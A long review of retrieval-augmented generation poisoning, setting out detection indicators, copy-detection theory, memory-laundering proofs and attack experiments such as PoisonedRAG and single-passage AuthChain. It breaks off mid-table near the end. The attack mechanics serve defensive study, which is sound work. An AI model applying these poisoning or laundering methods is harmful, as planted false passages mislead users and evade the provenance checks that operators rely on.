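# Indicators of poisoning in retrieval-augmented knowledge bases: provenance, source convergence, trust drift and contradiction

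## How retrieval poisoning works and what the four indicators mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a knowledge base. The knowledge base may hold documents, web pages, entries in a graph of facts, or notes that an AI agent saved during earlier work. Companies use RAG because it lets a model draw on recent or private material without retraining. However, anyone who can add or alter passages in the knowledge base can change the model's answers. Doing this deliberately is called retrieval poisoning or knowledge base poisoning, and the passages added or altered for this purpose are called poisoned passages.

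Four possible indicators of such poisoning are passages with little traceable origin, sources that suddenly agree, drift in embeddings or trust scores, and an unusual rate of contradictions. Interest in these signs comes partly from the failure of a simpler method, looking for text that reads oddly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 begin by tampering with the knowledge base before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 that mainly present defenses act at that point. Many of the defenses that act later assume poison looks abnormal, but recent poison is fluent and fits in with its surroundings. The survey recommends basing defenses instead on provenance, behavior across many queries, or a passage's causal influence.

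### From document to answer

Suppose a retailer's website has a help assistant that retrieves documents to answer questions. One of these documents is the refund policy, which gives customers 30 days to return a product.

A program first cuts the policy into passages, because a long document covers too many subjects to match well against one question. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested passages of 512 and 768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighboring passages shared 64 or 100 tokens so that a sentence at the boundary would keep its context. The knowledge base stores any sentence in this overlap twice, so a false sentence there has two chances of reaching the model.

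An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The knowledge base stores the passage, its embedding and, if the designers provided for it, a record of where the passage came from.

When a customer asks how long the refund window is, the retriever computes an embedding for the question as well and scores every passage against it. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of passage $T_i$ for question $Q$ is

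$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the two embeddings and Sim is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever passes on the $k$ passages with the highest scores, where $k$ is often small (Pereira and colleagues used 2, 3 and 5). Other retrievers match on shared words or follow links in a graph. The reader model receives the question and these passages and writes the answer.

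That score does not measure whether a passage is true. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. It must rank among the top $k$ for the target question, and it must lead the reader model to the attacker's answer when used as context. A handful of passages can meet both conditions, even in a knowledge base of millions.

### Who can write to the knowledge base

An attacker can use any route by which text enters the pipeline. If the knowledge base draws on Wikipedia, an attacker can edit the articles, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If a crawler collects pages from the web, the attacker can publish a page for it to find. Insiders, and often customers, can add text to a private company knowledge base. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open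 RAG System* (2026), lists helpdesk tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback and shared notes as places where ordinary users contribute text that a retriever may later serve to others. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists unauthorized access as well as abuse of the normal intake process.

Agent memory is a less familiar write point because the system itself does the writing. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the security project OWASP, a co-lead of the project's work on the subject describes the problem as an agent processing untrusted input and then carrying it into later tasks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) modeled this by adding to an agent's memory three short conversations asserting a false answer for each of 120 questions. The system stored them with the label "untrusted", and its ranking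 formula weighed that label alongside similarity to the question.

Such a label helps only while it stays attached. If an agent summarizes an untrusted web page and saves the summary as its own note, the note may include no record of the page, which is a simple case of laundering. Provenance records can also have gaps from before intake. RAND's *Data Provenance* cites an AI startup's observation that origin tracking typically begins when a system collects the data. The text's earlier history is available only if the source recorded it.

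### False facts, hidden instructions and training data

A poisoned passage can state something false, such as a refund window of 180 days. It can also contain instructions for the reader model to do something that neither the user nor the company asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In training-data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker alters the examples from which a model learns. The effect is then stored in the model's weights, so deleting a document from the knowledge base will not remove it.

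Official sources define poisoning differently. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves "data poisoning" for attacks on training data. It classifies knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, because in both cases the attacker controls a resource that the system reads while running. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers both false information and hidden instructions, and MITRE lists *Poison Training Data* separately. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is broader than NIST's definition because it includes the manipulation of "embedding data". A detection rate for "poisoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the testers used.

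A detector can be much better at catching some kinds of poisoning than others. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested one detector against several kinds of tampering, with about 15 poisoned samples for each. It caught every injected instruction but none of the passages in which the researchers had only swapped one name or number for another. Changing a number is enough to create a false refund rule. The four indicators apply mainly to this harder case, because a hidden instruction need not make any claim that another source could confirm or contradict.

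### The four indicators, on one example

Suppose the retailer's knowledge base contains 20 claims about refunds, four of which state the 30-day limit. Six new passages arrive in one week, all stating a 180-day limit. Three are in support tickets, two are in edits to the staff wiki, and one is in an uploaded file that looks like a policy summary. One person wrote all six, and the assistant soon starts telling customers they have 180 days.

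**Shallow provenance.** Provenance is the record of where a passage came from. One way to measure it is to count the verifiable steps back toward the evidence root, the original document or observation behind the claim. A step counts if someone can open the earlier record and confirm that the later one derives from it. The 30-day passage leads to a version of a help article, then to the approved policy, then to the legal department's sign-off, which makes three steps. A ticket passage leads to the ticket and stops at an account name that nobody checked. The operator decides how few steps count as shallow.

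Published provenance scores mostly don't measure how many steps back a claim can be traced. *SQuIREL* (2026), a measure for the public fact database Wikidata, combines the number of references per statement with the number of distinct references, leaving out those that only record an import from another Wikimedia project. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes a "provenance density" between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of verifiable claims in a text, weighted by each source's reputation and relevance. It cubes relevance, so a half-relevant source keeps only an eighth of its weight. Both scores reward breadth, so a claim with many references could do well on either even if each reference goes only one step back.

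**Source convergence** is the number of apparently separate sources that begin to make the same claim within a given period. For the 180-day claim, it rises from zero to six in a week. To compute it, a monitor has to recognize the same claim in different wordings and decide which sources count as separate. The second task is harder. One author wrote all six passages, but they arrived through three channels.

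The closest measurement researchers have made is of how similar passages are at a single moment. *GuardRAG* (2026) divides the average distance among poisoned passages by the average distance between poisoned and clean ones. Across three attacks and three question sets, the ratio was below 1 in 896 of 900 cases, meaning that the poisoned passages were closer to each other than to the clean text. The two conditions for a successful attack would explain this, since passages that must all match the same question and push the same answer have little room to differ. But the ratio doesn't measure when passages were added, so a cluster of copies that has been in the knowledge base for years would look the same as one added last week. Agreement between passages also doesn't show that they are malicious. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026),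 which presents a detector based on the recurrence of an answer across passages, states that the method cannot determine whether the resulting consensus is true or false, benign or malicious.

**Drift.** Drift is movement away from a baseline, and it can refer to two different things. With embeddings, the first difficulty is to find something that moves, because a fixed embedding model will always give an unchanged passage the same numbers. What can change is the average embedding $m$ of the passages that the retriever returns for refund questions. A monitor could track

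$$D_t = 1 - \cos(m_0, m_t)$$

where $m_0$ is the average on the baseline date and $m_t$ the average now. Some systems do relearn their embeddings as data arrives, and in those even old entries shift. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) calls this "representation drift" and gives a harmless example: adding the fact that France is in Europe may change the embeddings of both places.

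Trust drift is a source's current trust score minus its baseline score. If the retailer's system raises a source's score whenever other sources agree with it, six passages that agree with each other might raise the support-ticket channel's score from 0.4 to 0.6. Whatever the attacker sent through that channel next would then be treated as somewhat more credible.

**Contradiction rate** is the share of checked claims that conflict with another claim in the same knowledge base. Before the attack, none of the 20 refund claims conflicted. The attack adds six false claims, which conflict with the four that state the 30-day limit, so the rate becomes 10 in 26, or 38%. The rate counts both the true and the false claims in a conflict and does not show which are false. Automated checking also introduces errors. Giri and colleagues report that the language model they used to compare texts gave a contradiction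 score of about 0.99 to both genuine contradictions and unrelated passages. A usable rate therefore requires first pairing claims about the same subject.

A legitimate policy change could produce much of this pattern. If the retailer really extended its refund window to 180 days, several new passages would appear within days, the averages would move, and the new text would contradict old articles that nobody had deleted. Provenance would be the only indicator that could distinguish this change from poisoning, provided the company had documented its decision properly.

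### How established the names are

These are working definitions that the field has not agreed on. As of December 2026, no published study appears to test the four indicators as a set. The phrase "trust-embedding drift", which combines the two kinds of drift, also seems to have no standard definition. *Reconstructing Trust Embeddings from Siamese Trust Scores* (2025) uses similar wording for the hidden features behind scores that two software agents assign over time to devices, not documents.

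Two works come fairly close to testing the four indicators together. The detector of Giri and colleagues looks for contradictions between passages, embeddings that sit far from the rest, and suspicious phrasing and formatting, but it doesn't use origin or change over time. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) had AI agents audit scientific datasets, rather than passages, and compared the checks they ran. Consistency with other datasets had the strongest association with a high-risk verdict, with an odds ratio of about 648, compared with roughly 33 for verifying the associated paper and 30 for social credibility. However, the verdict was the agents' own final rating, made after they saw the results of the checks. The ratios therefore show which check weighed most in the agents' judgment, which may not be the check that best finds poison.

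### How to read a detection result

A detector either flags an item or leaves it alone, and the item is either poisoned or clean, which gives four possible outcomes. The main test by Giri and colleagues, with 100 samples and a mixture of tampering methods, came out like this:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 85 |

Recall is the share of poisoned items that the detector catches, here 6 of 15, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, here 0 of 85. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 6 of 6. The detector's accuracy was 91%, but flagging nothing would have scored 85%. The recall estimate is imprecise because there were so few poisoned samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%. Precision also depends on how common poison is. Where poison is rare, even a low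 false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If customers ask about the refund window in 50 different ways and the assistant answers "180 days" to 40 of them, the rate is 80%. Good recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate. A detector that removes five of the six false passages has a recall of 83%, but the sixth may still rank first for most of those questions. The rate can also fall without any detection, for instance when the reader model gives no answer, so Pereira and colleagues count abstentions and correct answers separately. Xu and colleagues warn against directly ranking rates from different studies, since each study gives its attacker different access and a different number of passages to plant.

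## Theory: what agreement and origin records can prove

The six refund passages might read the same whether one person wrote them all or six people each checked the policy. Before RAG existed, researchers who combine conflicting databases worked on a similar problem and found that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared facts.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, begin with five data sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source has every employer right. Two others copied a third source and added some errors, and these three can outvote the other two. A simple majority vote therefore gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

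Dong and colleagues find the copiers by using the fact that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two good sources often agree on the true answer without any contact, but they rarely give the same false answer by chance.

Suppose an independent source is wrong about any given item with probability $\varepsilon$, and is equally likely to give each of $n$ possible false values. Two independent sources then both give the true value with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. They both give one particular false value with probability $(\varepsilon/n)^2$, and there are $n$ such values, so the probability that they share an error is $\varepsilon^2/n$. If one source copies everything from the other, they always agree, and the value they share is true with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and false with probability $\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.2 and ten possible false values,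 this gives:

| Observation | Probability if independent | Probability if copying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Same false value | 0.004 | 0.20 | 50 to 1 |

The ratio measures how strongly the observation favors copying over independence. About 18 shared true values provide as much evidence of copying as one shared error.

These figures assume the copier copies everything. By default, Dong and colleagues assume it copies 80% of its values and supplies the rest itself, which lowers the ratios to about 40 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. Each item on which the two sources disagree then divides the odds of copying by five. If the initial chance of copying is 20%, one shared error raises it to about 91%, while one shared true value raises it only to 23%.

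The method reduces a copier's vote instead of ignoring it, because the copier may also contribute information of its own. Dong and colleagues count three agreeing sources as 2.08 votes instead of three if each pair has a 40% chance of dependence. They tested the method on real listings from 877 online bookstores. Majority voting found the right authors for 71 of the 100 books checked, and reducing the votes of suspected copiers raised this to 83. However, the bookstores were presumably not trying to deceive anyone.

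### When nobody knows which value is false

The difference between 50 to 1 and 1.25 to 1 depends on knowing whether the shared value is false, and a defender who knew that would not need to look for copying. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that finding the copiers and finding the true values depend on each other. Their algorithm estimates who copied, chooses the most likely values, and repeats both steps until the choices stop changing. In the employer example, the first round gave an 87% probability of dependence between two sources that shared only true values. This fell to 18% once the algorithm had settled on better values, while the probabilities for the real copiers stayed high.

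This works if the independent sources are accurate and numerous enough to pull the estimate toward the truth. In the refund example they might not be, because six passages give the 180-day limit and only four give the 30-day limit. If the algorithm accepted the majority value, it would see barely any evidence of copying among the six false passages, because they would appear to share a true value, and would instead suspect the four genuine passages of sharing an error. Those four probably do all derive from the same policy document, so the algorithm would be right that there was copying but would discount the wrong group. Dong and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing for copying from the first round, but a single disputed claim gives the algorithm little evidence.

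A later version of the model gives each value a probability of being true instead of treating it as simply true or false. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources share a value that has only a 1% chance of being true, and the evidence for copying is about 49 to 1. This evidence weakens quickly as the value's truth becomes less certain. If a defender thinks the shared value is as likely to be true as false, the same formula gives a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1, assuming the error rate of 0.2 and ten false values used above and a copier that copies everything.

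The method also becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes (*A Survey on Truth Discovery*, 2015). Dong and colleagues tested deliberate falsification in a simulation with 25 other sources, only five of them independent. Even 1,000 falsifiers that copied a single leader outright could not get one false value accepted. But four were enough when the leader was right about every other item and its followers took only about 80% of their other values from it. Falsifying five values at once took more than 700 of these more careful falsifiers, so in this simulation the method was weakest against an attacker who wants to change the answer to a single question.

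Another weakness is the assumption that errors spread evenly over the possible false values. Some misconceptions are much more popular than others, and text written by language models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If independent sources that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time in the example above, instead of 10%, the 50 to 1 ratio would fall to about 8 to 1. A shared error between two machine-written passages is therefore weaker evidence that one came from the other.

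### Reports that add no evidence

Copying matters to a defender because a copy may add nothing to what the system already has. In computer security, a Sybil attack involves a single participant posing as many. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds another voice but no further evidence about the question.

Let $\Theta$ be the unknown fact, $R$ the reports that the system has already accepted, and $Z$ a new report. The new report is an epistemic Sybil when

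$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ would reduce uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already had $R$. For example, an employee who has read the approved refund policy will learn nothing more about the refund window from a colleague's faithful summary of the policy.

This definition does not depend on wording or intent. An honest summary in entirely new words can be an epistemic Sybil, and two identical sentences may both add evidence if they come from people who checked separately. The definition does depend on what the system already has, so the same summary would be informative to someone who had not seen the policy.

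Reports derived only from one piece of evidence cannot together contain more information about the question than that evidence does, however many there are. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. But a language model that paraphrases a document may also correct or supplement it using knowledge from its training. The paraphrase then has a second source that a link to the document would not record.

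#### What the text of two reports cannot reveal

Bara then proves that no program can always distinguish copies from independent confirmation by reading the reports. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports both support it. Each report is right 70% of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, the claim has a 70% chance of being true. If the two are independent, the chance is

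$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.845$$

The reports are identical in the two cases, so a program given only the reports must return the same answer for both. That answer will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them. This holds even if the program is also given the 70% accuracy figure, which an operator would normally have to estimate.

Bara's proof rules out any method that uses only the text and identifies a common origin correctly in every case. Similar wording can still raise the probability of a common origin. The proof is consistent with the work on copy detection, because Dong and colleagues look at many items at once and add assumptions about how sources make errors, while the proof concerns a program that has neither multiple items nor such assumptions.

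Records of origin can supply some of the missing information. If they establish that a report derives only from material the system already has, the system can safely give it no extra weight. But two reports with no recorded common ancestor may still depend on each other through an unrecorded link, or their authors might have coordinated. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) treats this as an open problem for news, where outlets could agree on a false claim without copying each other's text. The six refund passages present the same difficulty, and only a record of the person behind them would reveal the connection.

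### How many independent sources several reports are worth

It would also be a mistake to count all reports from one evidence root as a single report. Two people who read the same long contract may notice different things, and one may correct the other's misreading. Bara models this with a numerical question, such as a company's revenue. The root document differs from the true value by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Each of $m$ readers then adds a separate reading error with variance $\nu^2$. The precision of their combined estimate, meaning one divided by its variance, is

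$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m}$$

As more people read the document, their reading errors average out and $\nu^2/m$ shrinks toward zero. The document's own error stays the same, so the precision cannot exceed $1/\sigma^2$. If each reader had a separate document, the precision would grow in proportion to the number of reports.

The limit is even lower when readers tend to misread the document in the same way, as copies of one language model might. If their reading errors have correlation $\gamma$, the limit falls to $1/(\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2)$, and adding more readers of the same kind cannot raise it.

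The same model gives an effective number of sources. If the errors of any two reports have correlation $\rho$, then $m$ reports are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Six reports with a correlation of 0.7 count as $6/4.5$, or about 1.33. Adding more reports hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is about 1.43. The result is quite sensitive to the correlation, though. At 0.3, the same six reports would count as 2.4.

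The formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed, every report has the same error variance, and every pair of reports has the same correlation. Bara warns that it is not generally the best rule when these conditions don't hold. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes the same discount for groups of sources that share an origin, but only as an approximation that is exact when the correlation is zero or one. Wu has neither estimated the correlation from data nor tested the discount. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources as "remarkably low".

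A company could not apply this formula directly to its refund passages. Errors in a choice between 30 and 180 days are not normally distributed, and nobody has measured how strongly the errors of support tickets and wiki edits correlate. The company could try to estimate the correlation from past claims whose answers it now knows, but the errors in an attacker's passages may not correlate in the same way. More importantly, the effective number never falls below one. If somebody invented the 180-day limit, the six passages contain no evidence for it, and even a weight of one is too high. The discount can limit what an attacker gains by repeating a claim, but it does not reduce the weight of the first false passage.

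### An experiment with more than 20,000 model calls

Bara tested these predictions by having a small language model read short, synthetic memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to combine the three into a total. Each memo also deviated from the company's "true" revenue by a random amount, so even a perfect reading would leave some error. Because the companies were fictional, the model could not have learned the answers in training.

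Two programs then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval. One treated every report as independent, while the other had a record of which reports came from the same memo. Bara measured coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contained the true revenue. A well-calibrated program should have coverage close to 0.95.

With 300 companies and one memo per company, the coverage of the program that assumed independence fell from 0.940 for a single report to 0.263 for 32 reports from the same memo, because its certainty increased far more than its accuracy. The coverage of the program that accounted for shared origin stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

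Bara also kept the number of reports at 16 and varied how many memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, the program that assumed independence had a coverage of 0.400. When each came from its own memo, both programs reached 0.927. This control shows that the number of reports did not by itself cause the low coverage.

Accounting for the shared origin still left a gap, which Bara attributes mainly to the model repeating its own misreadings. On a separate set of companies, the correlation between its reading errors was 0.719. A third program that included this correlation had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. Bara calls this last step exploratory because it was chosen after the simpler program had fallen short, but the third program's parameters came from data not used in the evaluation.

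#### Deduplication and wording

Another part of the experiment tested deduplication, which many systems use to stop repeated text from counting more than once. The deduplicator grouped reports whose explanations had similar embeddings and treated each group as one source. Bara gave it four reports at a time and independently varied whether they came from one memo or four and whether their explanations used similar wording.

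Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Moving from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the deduplicator either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo.

The test shows that changing the wording alone can make one source look like several, or several look like one. These numbers do not estimate how badly deduplication performs in ordinary use, because Bara replaced the model's own explanations with fixed templates. The templates described the task in general terms and did not draw on the individual memo, so the text contained almost no information about where a report came from. The wider experiment also used only one model and one kind of arithmetic task, so the exact size of the fall in coverage may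 not carry over to a company's knowledge base.

### Laundering and the record of origin

If text cannot reliably show where a claim came from, the system needs a record that does, and that record has to survive changes to the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) examines how that record can be lost in agents that keep memories between sessions. Laundering here means transforming an item so that its untrusted origin no longer shows but its effect on the agent remains.

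Louck describes two ways this can happen besides the agent's own summaries. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker wrote, which then appears to have the tool's backing. An attacker may also create source convergence deliberately by planting several untrusted items that agree with each other.

The analysis concerns the gate that decides whether a stored item may lead to a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data outside the company. Louck calls a gate malleable if laundering can raise an item's authority without approval from anyone trusted. Three theorems follow:

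- **Content and lineage are not enough.** Laundering can defeat any gate that relies on an item's content, or on links between items that a program infers from their content. A program called a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, found a failure in three steps: untrusted text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the system acts on the paraphrase.
- **The system must record the origin when it writes the item.** With this step switched off in the model, the checker again found a path to an unsafe action.
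- **Fixed origin labels plus independent support are sufficient.** The gate is safe if an item's origin label never becomes more trusted through rewriting, and if the system acts on untrusted material only when at least two independent trusted parties support it. A user can also approve the specific action.

The negative result about content and lineage is not very surprising given Louck's setup, because a gate that reads only what an attacker can change will be open to manipulation. Lineage and origin labels are both forms of provenance, but origin labels succeed where lineage fails because the system gets the information differently. A lineage program tries to work out afterwards what a note was based on, and it may find no link once the agent has reworded the source. Under Louck's scheme, the note inherits the untrusted label from its source material, and a tool's output inherits the label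 of its inputs. The drawback is that an accurate summary of an accurate web page also remains untrusted.

Making the lineage program stricter does not remove the trade-off. Louck tested a version that refused to act whenever an item's origin was unclear. It stopped attacks that used the agent's own summaries, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded. It also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin in the test.

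#### What the machine-checked proof covers

Louck checked a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement for two trusted supporters. The checker examined all 3,270 states reachable with the proposed gate and found no violation. It also confirmed that a condition guaranteeing safety still holds after any single step, even from states the system would never normally reach. Louck then argues by hand that this reasoning does not depend on the number of slots or sessions. This makes the extension to memories of any size plausible, but the extension has not been machine-checked.

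The proof also assumes that every origin label is correct when the system writes it. The label must come from an authenticated channel, never from the text itself, and the attacker must be unable to forge it. The retailer may find this condition hard to meet. If the company treats its staff wiki as a trusted channel, the two false edits about refunds will be labelled as trusted, and the gate will not stop them.

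The supporters must also be independent. Louck requires them to have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream data. In a test on three models, no attack succeeded when the attacker had compromised one supporter, but 67% succeeded when the attacker had compromised two independent ones. When the two compromised supporters belonged to the same administrative domain, 67% of attacks succeeded against a gate that only counted supporters, and none succeeded against one that checked their domains. Bara's problem of hidden dependence therefore applies to supporters too, since the system can only discount a connection between them if somebody has recorded it.

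Within these assumptions, the scheme performed as the theorems predict. Across eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defense that scored how trustworthy content was and 47% of the time against one based on lineage. None succeeded against Louck's gate, which allowed every legitimate action that had independent support.

However, the guarantee covers only actions, which is its main limitation for question answering. Untrusted memories can still influence what an agent tells a user, and Louck reports that this bias remained high under every defense, including the proposed one. In the refund example, the gate might stop the assistant from paying a refund on day 150, but it would not stop it from telling customers that they have 180 days. The company could require independent support before any passage reaches the reader model, or use origin labels to lower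 a passage's rank, but Louck's theorems do not prove that either would be safe.

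## Attack experiments: how little false text is needed

Even when an agent is restricted in what it may do with untrusted text, an attacker can still change its answers, so it matters how much false text this takes. Early experiments used several passages for each targeted question, but by 2025 researchers had attacks that worked with one. These experiments mostly measured whether the attack succeeded, not whether any of the four indicators would have detected it. However, the design of an attack often shows which traces it must leave.

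### Early attacks on the retriever and the reader

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked only the retriever. A program changed the words of a passage until its embedding was close to those of many questions. The researchers then added such passages to large collections and counted how often at least one appeared among the top 20 results for new questions. With an embedding model called Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test set. Four other embedding models were more resistant. When 50 passages were added, at least one reached the top 20 for between 18.8% and 80.9% of the questions, depending on the model. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, this rose to at least half of the questions for all four models.

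These passages were easy to recognize because they read like gibberish. They hardly worked on any embedding model except the one the attacker had tuned them for, and they had no effect on BM25, a retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. When Zou and colleagues ran this attack on a complete system, the retriever returned the planted passages almost every time, but the system gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 1–3% of the questions.

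Zou and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedRAG, also met the second condition, that a passage must lead the reader model to the attacker's chosen answer. They planted five passages per targeted question in knowledge bases of 2,681,468, 5,233,329 and 8,841,823 passages, and the system retrieved five passages per question. The eight reader models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna. An attacker who could see neither the retriever nor the reader model succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the model and knowledge base, and on more than 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations. The five passages for one question made up about 0.0002% of the smallest knowledge base, whereas poison made up 1.2% of the corpus in a later experiment on agent memory.

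These rates come from a program that searches the system's output for the attacker's chosen answer, which can overcount successful attacks. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, checking the answers by hand gave a rate of 92%, compared with the program's 97%.

The high rates also do not mean that the models preferred false text to true text. With five planted passages and five retrieved ones, they usually saw no true passage at all. Zou and colleagues therefore varied how many of the five retrieved passages were false, which gave these success rates:

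| False passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false passage among four genuine ones was enough for the attack to succeed on about half of the questions. Retrieving many more passages lowered the share of false text but did not stop the attack. With 50 retrieved passages, about five of them false, it still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

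Someone monitoring the system's general performance would probably not have noticed the attack. Only three of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted retrieved a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. Removing exact duplicates did not affect the success rate because the planted passages all differed in wording, and deliberate paraphrases would pass the same filter. A filter for unnatural text could catch most of the planted passages only by also flagging a large share of the clean ones.

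### One passage per question

A lone false passage is at a disadvantage because reader models tend to favor answers that recur across several retrieved passages and answers that agree with what the models learned in training. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) present AuthChain, an attack designed to overcome both tendencies with one document that addresses every part of the question and claims recent backing from a recognized institution.

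Averaged over six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3), AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one passage, averaged about 60%, 45% and 56% on the same datasets. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, another 2025 paper, also limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

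Claims of authority seem to make false documents much more effective. *One Shot Dominance* includes a test on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieved text. When three quarters of the supplied documents were correct, plain false documents changed about 9% of the answers, averaged over the three GPT models. Adding claims of official backing to the false documents raised this to about 45%.

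Two defenses made AuthChain less successful but did not stop it. One has the reader model explain which passages support its answer, and AuthChain still succeeded on about 42% of questions on average. The other compares the passages with the model's own knowledge, which lowered the average to about 33%.

An attack that uses only one passage doesn't create the cluster that convergence checks detect. In the refund example, the attacker would add a single document stating the 180-day limit, and the number of sources making that claim would rise from zero to one, as it does for any new fact. A monitor couldn't measure the distance between false passages, and copy detection couldn't find a shared error, because there would be only one false passage.

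The document would still contradict the genuine refund policy. It also claims official backing, so a provenance check might expose it by failing to find the institution's statement. Chang and colleagues recommend checking the evidence behind such claims and watching for repeated use of similar authority statements. Watching for repetition could help against an attacker with many targets, who still needs 100 documents to change the answers to 100 questions. Those documents might share an author, an upload date or a style even though each makes a different claim.

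### Retrievers, depth and the number of databases

The same attack can work much better or worse depending on the system's design. Pereira and colleagues ran a poisoning attack on 432 configurations and used a regression to estimate the average effect of each design choice. Their reader models were Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b.

The reader model had the largest effect on the attack success rate, which was about 17 percentage points higher with gpt-oss-120b. This model was also less likely to withhold an answer. Compared with BM25, a retriever that follows links in a graph lowered the success rate by about 14 points, and one based on embeddings by about 7.

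BM25 therefore did worst here, although the attack by Zhong and colleagues had failed completely against it. This is probably because Zhong and colleagues tuned their passages to an embedding model, while the passages in the newer study share many words with the question, which raises their BM25 score. No single retriever is safest against every attack.

Retrieving more passages can help or hinder an attack. In one study, going from two retrieved passages to five raised the chance that poison appeared among them by about 9 percentage points. Zou and colleagues saw their attack's success rate fall when they retrieved more than five. These findings are compatible because retrieving more passages gives poison more chances to appear, but once all the poisoned passages have been retrieved, any others must be clean.

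Pereira and colleagues also tested systems that search two databases with the same contents. Adding a clean second database lowered the attack's success rate by about 4 points. Poisoning the second one too raised it by about 6, more than cancelling the benefit. Repeating a false claim across databases therefore helps the attacker, but it may not produce a clear convergence signal. Every clean passage also appeared twice, so a monitor that counted the databases as separate sources would have shown agreement everywhere.

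The way the system split documents into passages made little difference, but the effect of the retriever depended strongly on the question set. All these figures are averages over 100 selected pairs of questions.

### How the amount and kind of falsehood matter

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) isolated the reader model by editing passages after the retriever had chosen them. The system gave three passages to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The edits swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation. Fasolino called the model "fooled" if it answered correctly from the clean passages but not from the edited ones.

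| Passages actually edited | Fooled (95% interval) | Repeated the false detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
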